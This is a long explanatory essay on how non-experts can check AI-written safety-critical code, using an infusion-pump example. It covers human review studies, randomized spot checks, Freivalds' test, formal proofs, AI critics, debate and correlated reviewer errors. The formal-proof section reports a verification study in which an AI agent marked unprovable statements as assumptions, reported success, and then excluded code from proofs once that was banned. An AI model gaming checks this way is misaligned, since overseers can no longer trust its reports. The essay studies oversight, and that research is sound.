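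An AI wrote and ran code for eight tasks, using 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary TV company. The participants read a plain-English account of its methods and results, which the researchers had checked for accuracy. They had to restate the method in their own words before listing the shortcomings. A highlighted note on every task warned them that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Participants received $8, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus.

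They caught no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some of the flaws that could have led to a bad business decision. A lack of technical knowledge explains only part of this, because most of them also failed to notice that the AI had ignored seasonal effects when it explained peaks in sales, which takes only basic marketing knowledge to spot. They were better at spotting wrong statements than missing ones. When the AI chose new variables for predicting sales, nobody named one that it should have added. Some also objected to things that were right.

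Virk and Liu then tried two aids on 18 new participants. They split every account into separate steps, and for half of the tasks they also listed two alternatives to each step. One task asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tried only $1,000. In the first survey, 5 of 10 people noticed this. With separate steps alone, 8 of 9 people noticed, but only 4 of 9 did when the alternatives were added.

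The steps made a large difference only for this simple flaw, and the groups were so small that the improvement could be due to chance. The alternatives seemed to help on four other tasks, though mostly with flaws that had little to do with the alternatives themselves. Clear steps take almost no extra work, so the manager should ask for them, but they don't make her a reliable reviewer. The study also left out faults visible only in the code, so its participants had an easier job than she does.

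### Students who mark an AI's solutions

*Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions* (Rape, 2026) reports early results from people with some training. In a course on the strength of materials, 24 students took exams, each with two ordinary problems and two AI solutions to evaluate. Nobody told them how good the AI solutions were. The students averaged 21.2 points out of 25 on the AI solutions and 19.1 on the ordinary problems.

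They did worse at judging the AI's solution than at solving the ordinary problem on only one of the eight topics, stress concentration (18 versus 21.25). Rape had asked the AI for a mostly correct solution with several errors, but he judged this one fundamentally flawed. One question proves little, and they earned marks for good explanations as well as for finding errors, so the scores don't give a miss rate. But the result makes sense, because a solution that takes the wrong approach may have no single wrong line to point to.

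If the pump company has an AI plant faults to test its reviewers, an expert needs to check the answer key, because the AI can get that wrong too. In an example in the paper, Rape asked the AI to solve a problem about a beam held up by a pin and two rods, to include several errors, and to list them. The first item on the list is not an error, since the "correct" equation is the original with every sign reversed. Another item has the effect of an error backwards, because the wrong formula for the rods' area makes the stresses too small, not too large. The list also omits an error in the balance of vertical forces, which leaves out the pin.

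### What makes a check feasible

A non-expert struggles to answer "What is wrong with this?" because she has to search everything and can't tell when she has finished. A feasible check is local (she needs to look at only a small part of the work), has a definite answer, and has a known probability of exposing a fault. The pricing flaw was local and had a definite answer, since anyone can compare "between $800 and $1,200" with "$1,000", but the missing variables had neither property.

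Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model these conditions mathematically, using the theory of interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited resources questions a prover with unlimited computing power. In their main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser repeatedly picks a requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. The AI points to the relevant entries, and the organiser compares them with the original records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks pass.

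The false-pass bound *q* is the highest probability with which a wrong claim can pass one check. A wrong claim then passes *n* checks with probability at most *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. The bound must hold whatever the AI says, so the organiser writes the complete list of requirements before the conversation starts and chooses from it at random. Otherwise the AI's answers could lead her away from the conflict. She may ask for explanations, but even convincing ones don't count as evidence.

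### Why spot checks miss a single fault

Suppose the pump's specification contains 200 requirements and the code violates one of them. If the manager picks 50 at random and tests each perfectly, she has a 25% chance of finding the violation. For a 95% chance, she would have to test 190, so she might as well test them all.

The model leads to the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues consider a schedule with ten sessions and 100 requirements, where the organiser picks a requirement at random from the full list for each check and carries out 90% of her checks correctly. She would need 332 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. If she instead checked each requirement once, without mistakes, she would know after 100 checks whether the schedule was bad.

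Spot checks work much better when faults are common. If the code violated 20 of the 200 requirements, the manager's 50 checks would find at least one violation more than 99% of the time. Spot checks can therefore show that the work is generally poor, but they cannot rule out a single dangerous fault.

### Freivalds' test

Some claims allow a much stronger check. Engineering calculations often multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of single numbers. If an AI claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*, a supervisor can check the answer with far less computation by using a method that the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds described in 1977.

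1. Toss a coin for each column of *C*, and write the results as a list *r*, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*, which just means adding up the columns of *C* that got heads.
4. Reject *C* if the results of steps 2 and 3 differ.

This takes about 3 million multiplications. The two results always agree if *C* is right, and agree at most half the time if it is wrong.

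To see why, take *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the AI writes 51 instead of 50. If only the second column gets heads, step 3 gives 22 and 51, while step 2 gives 22 and 50, so the test exposes the mistake. If only the first column gets heads, both steps give 19 and 43, and the wrong answer passes. Two of the four possible results of the two coin tosses expose the mistake.

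The same reasoning works for matrices of any size and any number of mistakes. If a number in *C* is wrong, turning over only the coin for its column changes the gap between the two results, so the gap can't be zero for both positions of the coin. At least one position therefore reveals the mistake, and a single round misses it at most half the time. If the checker tosses the coins again for each round, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten rounds.

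Each spot check looks at one requirement out of 200, so the chance of hitting the bad one shrinks as the list grows. Each round of Freivalds' test combines about half of the columns in one comparison, so even a single wrong number among a million changes the result half the time. The chance of catching a mistake also doesn't depend on how rarely the AI makes one. If one matrix product in 10,000 is wrong, running ten rounds on every product will catch the error at least 99.9% of the time. A computer can run the test, so it doesn't rely on a person staying attentive.

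The manager can use the same idea with a scale. Suppose the pump gives 200 doses in a test run and one is wrong. If she weighs 50 of them separately, she has a 25% chance of finding the error. If she collects all 200 in one container and compares the weight with the programmed total, she finds it every time, as long as the scale is precise enough. Two opposite errors could cancel out, but if she tosses a coin before each dose and collects only the heads, she misses them at most half the time. She can repeat the run with new tosses to reduce that chance. The test covers only the doses in the run, so it would expose the Medfusion fault only if the run included the sequence that triggers it.

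Few engineering claims come with a test like this, and the test checks only the calculation the AI did, which may be the wrong one. In Rape's beam problem, anyone can confirm that the forces the AI calculated satisfy its equations, but those equations leave out the pin.

### When the person makes mistakes

People also make mistakes when they carry out checks. Zhang and colleagues write *c* for the lowest probability that the person carries out a check correctly. A check is guaranteed to work only when it is carried out correctly, so a wrong claim passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). In the worst case for sound work, every mistake leads to a rejection, and the work passes *n* checks with probability *c*<sup>*n*</sup>.

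The table applies these formulas to a check that, like Freivalds' test, passes a wrong result with probability at most one half. Its values are for the case where the AI always supplies the details the person needs.

| Checks | Wrong work accepted, at most (1 slip in 100) | Sound work accepted, at least (1 slip in 100) | Wrong work accepted, at most (1 slip in 10) | Sound work accepted, at least (1 slip in 10) |
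|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 99% | 55% | 90% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 95% | 5.0% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 90% | 0.25% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 82% | 0.0006% | 12% |

A careless checker still catches nearly all wrong work after ten checks, but may also reject most of the sound work. More checks increase these false rejections, because each gives sound work another chance to fail. The manager would probably ask a colleague to repeat a failed check before sending the code back. Repeating the check is sensible, but it changes the acceptance rule, so the paper's guarantees no longer apply as they stand.

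Several small checks can be better than one large one. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two 20-by-20 matrices directly with running five rounds of Freivalds' test. They assume that a person does the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, so this check lets through up to 6.2% of wrong answers. The five rounds let through at most 3.3% and accept at least 91% of correct answers. But this result depends on a guess about how hard the full multiplication is. When the researchers halved the assumed difficulty, the full multiplication also met both of their targets.

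Nobody has tested the model on people. The researchers ran simulations in which a second AI took the human's role, but it used neither the prescribed checks nor the acceptance rule, so the simulations don't measure how often a person would make a mistake. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable. Dividing work into small pieces may therefore not help much unless each piece has a definite answer.

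### Proofs that a computer checks

Zhang and colleagues exclude claims about what a program does on every input, the claims that matter most for the pump. A machine-checked proof can establish some of them. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) describes how people or AI systems write a formal specification (the requirement in mathematical language), write the code, and prove that the code satisfies the specification. A program called a proof checker then accepts or rejects the proof. Anyone can read the result, which covers rare sequences of key presses as fully as common ones.

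For the pump, one theorem might be the rule from property-based testing that the pump never delivers more than the programmed dose. But a pump that never delivers anything also satisfies this theorem, so somebody still has to judge whether it is the right theorem to prove.

Proofs used to take highly skilled engineers a long time, but AI has greatly reduced the effort. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports results on DafnyBench, a set of programs stripped of the hints that a proof tool needs. The best score for a single model rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% in a later one.

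In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, including encryption routines and secure connections. The proof tool confirmed 49,280 statements about the code. The human supervisor wrote no code or proofs. Three of the modules took about 16 hours of supervision in total and cost €150. One of these took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work, though Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only.

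The number of proofs is less impressive than it sounds, because for most modules they showed only that the code was free of certain run-time errors, such as reading outside an array, and not that it computed the right result. The proofs missed at least two faults. In one, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for encryption keys. The software connected to an independent program, OpenSSH, but the first encrypted message failed. In the other, a routine worked for the smallest of several key settings but failed for the larger ones. Only tests that compared its output with published answers revealed this. A non-expert can run both kinds of test, because they only need to see whether the message arrives or the numbers match.

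The agent also cheated by marking some statements it couldn't prove as assumptions and reporting success. After Philipp prohibited this, it excluded parts of the code from the proof. Some exclusions are legitimate, so he left these to human reviewers instead of banning them automatically. A text search finds both kinds of mark, so the pump manager can ask for a list of everything assumed or excluded, with a reason for each item. An expert may have to judge the reasons, but the manager will notice if they are missing.

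The proof checker can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, a widely used proof tool, that made it accept a bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The software around the proved code can also fail. According to *Formally Verified Code* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026), AI agents had proved that a compression program, lean-zip, was correct, but fuzzing still found two bugs. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, as kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports. The other let an attacker stall the program, and a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026) attributes it to a missing specification. Finding these two bugs took 105 million test runs, so the proofs were still worth having.

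### Whether the theorem states the right requirement

Errors in specifications are a much bigger problem than errors in proof checkers. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built formal specifications for 500 real problem reports from open-source software, each with a known fix. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85% of the problems, judged by hidden tests. AI auditors then looked for inputs on which its fixes behaved differently from the known ones, and after that only 58% of the 500 problems still counted as solved.

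When the researchers gave the model a correct formal specification, it solved about 95% of the tasks. When it had to write its own, it did no better than with no specification. Language models that audited its specifications accepted only 56%, and usually rejected the others because they covered only part of the required behaviour. The auditors also rejected 92% of the specifications that went with failed fixes, compared with 51% of those that went with successful ones. Their judgments are fallible, so these rates are approximate. If they are roughly right, an AI's specifications tend to leave out required behaviour, which is the kind of flaw that Virk and Liu's participants were worst at noticing.

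Human experts make mistakes in specifications too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems with human-written specifications. They found arguably wrong specifications for 80 problems, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. For another 13, the plain-English description had more than one reasonable interpretation. A pump's requirements are much harder to state than those of a short programming exercise.

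The manager cannot realistically check the work by reading a formal specification. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, whether sets of formal rules would keep a player in a simple computer game safe and let it complete its task. On average they were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve the rules, so they did worse on the faulty ones. Engineers also struggle with specifications. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), conducted at Bosch, most participants said that inconsistent specifications were hard to identify and understand, even though most of them used automated tools. An AI could translate the formulas into plain English, but the manager would then again be judging an AI's summary.

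### Testing a specification without reading it

The manager can find out what a specification requires by having someone break the code on purpose. Ma and colleagues accepted a specification for their benchmark only if the original faulty code failed the proof. They also changed the correct code one operator at a time and required most of the changed versions to fail. The manager can ask a programmer to remove the blocked-tubing alarm from a copy of the pump code and run the proof again. If the altered code still passes, the proof does not depend on the alarm, and she can send the specification back even if she doesn't understand it.

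The manager can also check the specification against concrete cases. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a method that turns each test case into a small theorem about the specification. For the pump, one case might test whether the specification allows an interrupted dose to restart from the beginning. A pharmacist supplies the right answer, and the proof tool determines whether the specification matches it. Sometimes the tool can't find a proof either way, and developers may then ask a language model to decide. The manager should still count these cases as unresolved, because the model's answer isn't a proof.

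Both methods reveal an omission only if somebody thinks to test for it. Nurses and pharmacists, rather than the agent that wrote the specification, should therefore give the manager a list of safeguards to remove and cases to test.

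## Adding AI critics, debate and second reviewers

No measurement or proof can settle some questions about the pump code, such as whether an alarm message will make sense to a tired nurse or whether the design leaves out something important. For these, the manager has to rely on her own judgement or somebody else's. She can ask an AI critic to read the agent's work and list its flaws. She can have two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of her, which researchers call debate. She can also give the work to a second reviewer, human or machine, who goes through it separately.

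AI helpers cost little, so she could use several at once. How much safer that makes the pump depends on how many faults each helper finds and whether the helpers find different ones.

### What AI critics find

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites work from 2022 and 2024 in which criticism from language models helped people find flaws in summaries and AI-written code, although the critics also reported problems that did not exist. In the 2022 work, larger models were better critics but also produced output that was harder to criticise. Using a more capable critic may therefore only offset the added difficulty of checking a more capable model's work.

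Recent results for ordinary code vary widely across the benchmarks compared in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026). On one, single tools found 20% to 32% of the problems, and four tools together found 41.5%. On another, the best tool scored 73% to 77%. On a third, when tools tried to find as many problems as possible, only about 5% of their comments were right.

False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose a critic catches 70% of the bad changes to the pump code and wrongly objects to 10% of the good ones. If 10 changes in 2,000 are bad, it raises 7 justified objections and 199 unjustified ones. The manager can't tell them apart, so a programmer has to look into about 30 objections for every real fault found. At ten changes a week, that is roughly one objection a week, which the company could probably handle.

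Yang and colleagues studied changes to the instruction files that coding agents read. These files contain plain-English rules about which commands to run in a project and which files never to touch, and no compiler or test can check them. The researchers collected concerns that human reviewers had raised about such changes in open-source projects and confirmed that the concerns were sound. Three AI reviewers then examined 446 of the changes, with access to the whole project. Of the 1,912 human concerns, OpenCode raised 3.9%, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together they raised 6.9%.

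In the projects themselves, 19.0% of the AI reviewers' comments were about spelling, formatting or layout, compared with 2.8% of the human reviewers' comments. Another 39.5% of the AI comments only summarised the change, which looks like a review but doesn't assess anything. People's most common concern was that something was missing (24.6% of their comments, against 5.4% for AI).

The AI reviewers missed substantive concerns in the test. Project authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three reviewers missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one caught. None caught any of the 38 passages about files, commands or practices that had never existed. OpenCode described one file's folder structure as correct, although the file referred to a folder that did not exist.

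These percentages understate what the AI reviewers contributed, because valid concerns that no human had raised weren't counted. They should also be compared with the overlap between human reviewers, since two people who review the same work often raise different points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026; not the Kim who studied aneurysm scans) compared the official reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals with reviews by three AI systems. On average, a human reviewer raised 25.8% of another human's criticisms, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human's criticisms.

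Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, important and backed by evidence 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer the scientists rated best on each paper. A smaller share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct (86.2% against 92.3%), but a larger share of its correct ones were important. The researchers limited the AI systems to five criticisms per paper, which probably raised the systems' averages by discouraging minor points.

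The two studies matched criticisms by different rules, so the gap between 27% and 4% is not exact, but it is too large to ignore. It probably comes from the material being reviewed. A scientific paper comes with its methods and often its data and code, so a reviewer can find most of what is needed to criticise it. But whether a project needs a certain rule, or has outgrown it, depends on things that only its maintainers may know. Older models don't explain the gap, because the instruction-file study used newer ones.

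The pump's code is more like the scientific papers in this respect, and its specification is more like the instruction files. An AI critic is therefore worth running on the code, but if it reports no problems with the specification, the manager shouldn't take that as evidence that nothing is missing. She should give it the code one part at a time, since the scientists often saw AI reviewers lose track of content across long papers and their supplementary files.

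### Two AI systems arguing before a judge

An AI critic's false claim may sound as convincing as a true one. Debate gives another AI a reason to expose the false claim, in the hope that a person can recognise the better argument even if they could not have made it themselves.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, one true and one false. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

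Other participants had a single AI adviser, which argued for the statement researchers had assigned to it, whether true or false. Their share of correct answers went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but they became more confident. A supervisor who asks the AI that wrote the pump's code to explain why the code is safe could likewise become more confident without judging it more accurately.

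The study's 507 participants were spread over five experiments. The percentages imply that 92 people judged the debates and 80 had the single adviser. With 53 right answers out of 92, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so people who read a debate may do no better than chance. Their accuracy also started below 50%, partly because the researchers had made sure that about half of them held a wrong belief about the subject. Some of the improvement may have come from people who gave up that belief and guessed.

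The participants judged factual claims rather than designs. They knew that exactly one of two statements was true, whereas the pump code may contain any number of faults, or none, and a debate can't cover a fault that neither side mentions. Even if the result carried over, a manager would be right only 57.6% of the time, which is far too low for safety decisions.

Carro and colleagues found ways to get more accurate answers from the debates. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of judgements were that confident. When the researchers combined the answers that members of small groups had given separately, and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy reached 65.3%. Letting people discuss their answers after the debate did not improve accuracy.

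Debate often failed to help when another AI was the judge. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. A company that replaces its human judge with a panel of AI judges may therefore make worse decisions.

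Earlier experiments found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but helped little or not at all when the judge could see everything. The pump manager falls between these cases. She has the code but can't read it, so a debater who quotes a line of it gives her nothing she can check.

Elasky and his co-authors studied when an opposing voice helps. In their experiments, one AI solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its answer, and a weaker AI judged whether the answer was right. In some runs, an AI critic also said whether it agreed. In three of the five model combinations tested, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points and reduced the rate at which it accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic made no difference in the other two.

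The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two combinations that failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less once it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and their judges were not people. But human judges plausibly need to test a critic's claims too, given how readily radiologists go along with a machine.

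They also found that a single critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit of a full debate. This suggests a simpler procedure for the pump, in which the critic must name a sequence of key presses that makes it fail. The manager can then spend a few minutes trying the sequence herself, and if the pump fails, it doesn't matter how well the critic argued. Any claim she can't test this way has to go to someone who can judge it. Unlike the checks in the interactive-proof model, debate doesn't guarantee a limit on how often wrong claims get through.

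### How much a second check adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the faults in the pump code. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. People usually have this calculation in mind when they add a reviewer.

Real faults differ in difficulty. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of the easier half and 50% of the harder half, which still averages 30%. Both then miss 1% of the easier faults and 25% of the harder ones, or 13% of all faults. Most of the faults one reviewer misses are hard, so the other misses 43% of them instead of 30%.

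For two equally good reviewers who work separately, the rate at which both miss a fault is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across faults. Here that is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. If every reviewer misses the same faults and catches all the others, the variance is at its maximum and the second reviewer catches nothing new.

| Reviewers | Misses unrelated | Half the faults easy, half hard | Same 30% defeats everyone |
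|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 13% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 6.3% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 30% |

Two reviewers can also miss fewer than 9% of faults if they are good at different things. Suppose a programmer misses 10% of the coding faults and 50% of the dosing faults, while a pharmacist misses 50% of the coding faults and 10% of the dosing faults. If there are equally many of each, each reviewer still misses 30% overall, but together they miss 5%. By this arithmetic, adding a pharmacist to a programmer catches more faults than adding another equally good programmer.

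All these figures assume that one objection is enough to stop a change. If three reviewers with unrelated misses decide by majority vote, a fault gets through whenever at least two of them miss it, which happens 21.6% of the time instead of 2.7%. Voting worked for Carro's participants because they had to choose between two answers and both kinds of mistake counted equally. For the pump, a missed fault is far worse than a delay, so the company should investigate every objection. That will mean more false alarms. If each of three reviewers objects to 10% of the good changes, at least one of them will object to about 27% if their mistakes are unrelated, fewer if their mistakes tend to coincide, and more if they rarely do.

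In the comparison of scientific reviews, AI reviewers tended to miss the same criticisms. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the criticisms that human reviewers made. Three would have raised about 61% between them if their misses were unrelated, but they raised 46.3%, even though they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also paired each criticism from one reviewer with each from another. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from two humans. The AI reviews were about half as long as the human ones, which by itself would roughly double the rate of matches, so about a threefold difference remains.

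The three AI reviewers overlapped much less on the instruction files. Together they caught 6.9% of the concerns, close to the 8.2% expected if their misses had been unrelated. But their diversity helped little, because each reviewer missed more than 95% of the concerns.

### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

The best-known evidence on shared mistakes comes from the experiment that undermined the case for running several versions of a program and taking the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each of the 27 programs they wrote had to pass 200 random tests before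 it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times, given their individual failure rates. This happened 1,255 times, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

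About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact mathematics this gives the same answer, but in borderline cases a computer's limited precision makes it wrong. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, other students calculated the angle at one of them. That angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, but the students tested for only one of the two.

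Knight and Leveson blamed the shared faults on gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not on the specification, which earlier researchers had already used and corrected. Working at different universities gave little protection, since every shared fault they analysed involved programs from both. Experience didn't give much protection either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

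The experiment used students and one small program, and the experimenters warned that the result might not extend to other software. They concluded that several versions together are less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, not that using several versions is useless. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli note in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) that some critics disputed the experiment but that later experiments confirmed its conclusion.

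*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems, giving the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the entry test. In a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. The same few faults appeared in programs written by different agents and in different languages, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous.

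Voting still helped, and it cost very little money. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million tests, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. About two-thirds of all possible trios never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once.

These experiments compared authors with each other, so they don't directly measure how well one AI reviews another's code. A reviewer can run the code and look for cases that break it, and so may catch mistakes that the reviewer would also have made. But a reviewer who shares the false belief behind a mistake is likely to miss it. The four students who thought comparing cosines was safe would probably have approved that comparison in each other's programs.

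Using one model as both author and reviewer is much like asking the same programmer twice. Reviewing in a fresh session removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but the reviewer still has the same training. A model from another family should do better, though perhaps by less than a company might expect, since Ron and colleagues found the same faults in programs by different agents.

An AI reviewer is also less likely to pick up the author's assumptions if it doesn't see the code. The company can give it only the specification and ask what the pump should do in 50 awkward situations. Where its answers differ from the pump's behaviour, somebody who knows the field has to decide which is right. Agreement proves less, because both can be wrong in the same way. People long ago proposed accepting any output that two separately written programs agreed on, but the shared faults Knight and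 Leveson found could have passed that test.

The company's reviewers may share blind spots even though it has never seen them miss the same fault. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Anyone who concluded from this that the programs fail independently would rate a system of three of them more than 300 times as reliable as it is. Shared misses are even harder to notice among reviewers, because a fault that everyone misses stays hidden until the pump fails.

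A company can plant faults in the work to measure how much two reviewers' misses overlap. Suppose the reviewers work separately on the same 20 faults and each misses six. If their misses were unrelated, about two would be the same. If five are the same, the second reviewer caught only one fault that the first missed, and the company should replace one of them with someone who has different knowledge.

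## Keeping reviewers attentive when most of the work is correct

A reviewer who knows what a disabled alarm looks like in code can still approve a change that disables one, because the previous 199 changes were fine. People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it with an artificial baggage-screening task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

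Professionals miss rare targets too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours. With cancer in half of the cases, they missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six radiologists found 7, and at least one of them found each of the other 8.

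The two readings differed in setting as well as in the number of cancers, since one was clinical work and the other was obviously a study. But Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should, if anything, have tried harder when they thought the patients were real.

Detection may get much worse when targets appear less than 1% of the time. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If one in 200 changes to the pump code (0.5%) is bad, any particular kind of bad change, such as a disabled alarm, is rarer still.

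### Why people overlook what they can recognise

People miss rare targets partly because they stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that they can get so used to answering "absent" that they do it too quickly. Their minds also wander, and Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses in their study of 60 people to this (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

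People also want stronger evidence before they report something rare, which is often sensible. Suppose an odd-looking line appears in 80% of bad changes and 5% of good ones. If half of all changes are bad, a change with such a line is bad 94% of the time. If only one in 200 is bad, that figure falls to about 7%. A reviewer who dismisses the odd line will usually be right, but for a pump, a 7% chance of a disabled alarm is far too high to ignore.

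None of these experiments involved code. A baggage screener spends seconds on a bag, while a programmer reviewing a change spends minutes or hours and can also run the program. But both have to decide when to stop looking. If the effect carries over to code review, reviewers will do worse than participants did in the experiments on wrong AI advice, where errors were common.

### Supervisors who lose their practice

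*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a related problem in automated industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch for trouble and step in when it comes. But few people can watch a process in which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour and still do it well. Operators also lose the skill they need to step in, because they no longer do the routine work that maintained it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in operator training.

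The pump company's senior programmer learned where dose calculations go wrong by writing and repairing them. If he now only approves the agent's changes, he gets less of that practice every year, and a newly hired junior colleague may never get any.

In the best-known measurement of lost skill, the 2025 colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviewed, doctors working without AI found growths less often after AI had become routine. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 examinations. But the study compared only two periods of about three months and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so different patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may have got used to having help and lost attention more than ability.

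### More changes than people can read

Attention also suffers when reviewers have too much to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that they should double their output with AI. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the main code. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The paper attributes only part of this increase to AI, with a main estimate of 1.46 times.

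| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This suggests that reviewers could carefully review only a fairly fixed number and simply approved the rest.

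The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this share is a poor measure of rare, serious faults. Developers reverse a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and a handful of dangerous changes would barely affect the share among 196,212 pull requests.

Studies of public projects disagree about whether people are checking less. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though some maintainers may have looked at the code without leaving a record. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of accepted agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the share for human-written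 changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that pull requests with traces of AI had a review rate typically 8.1 percentage points lower than others, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap.

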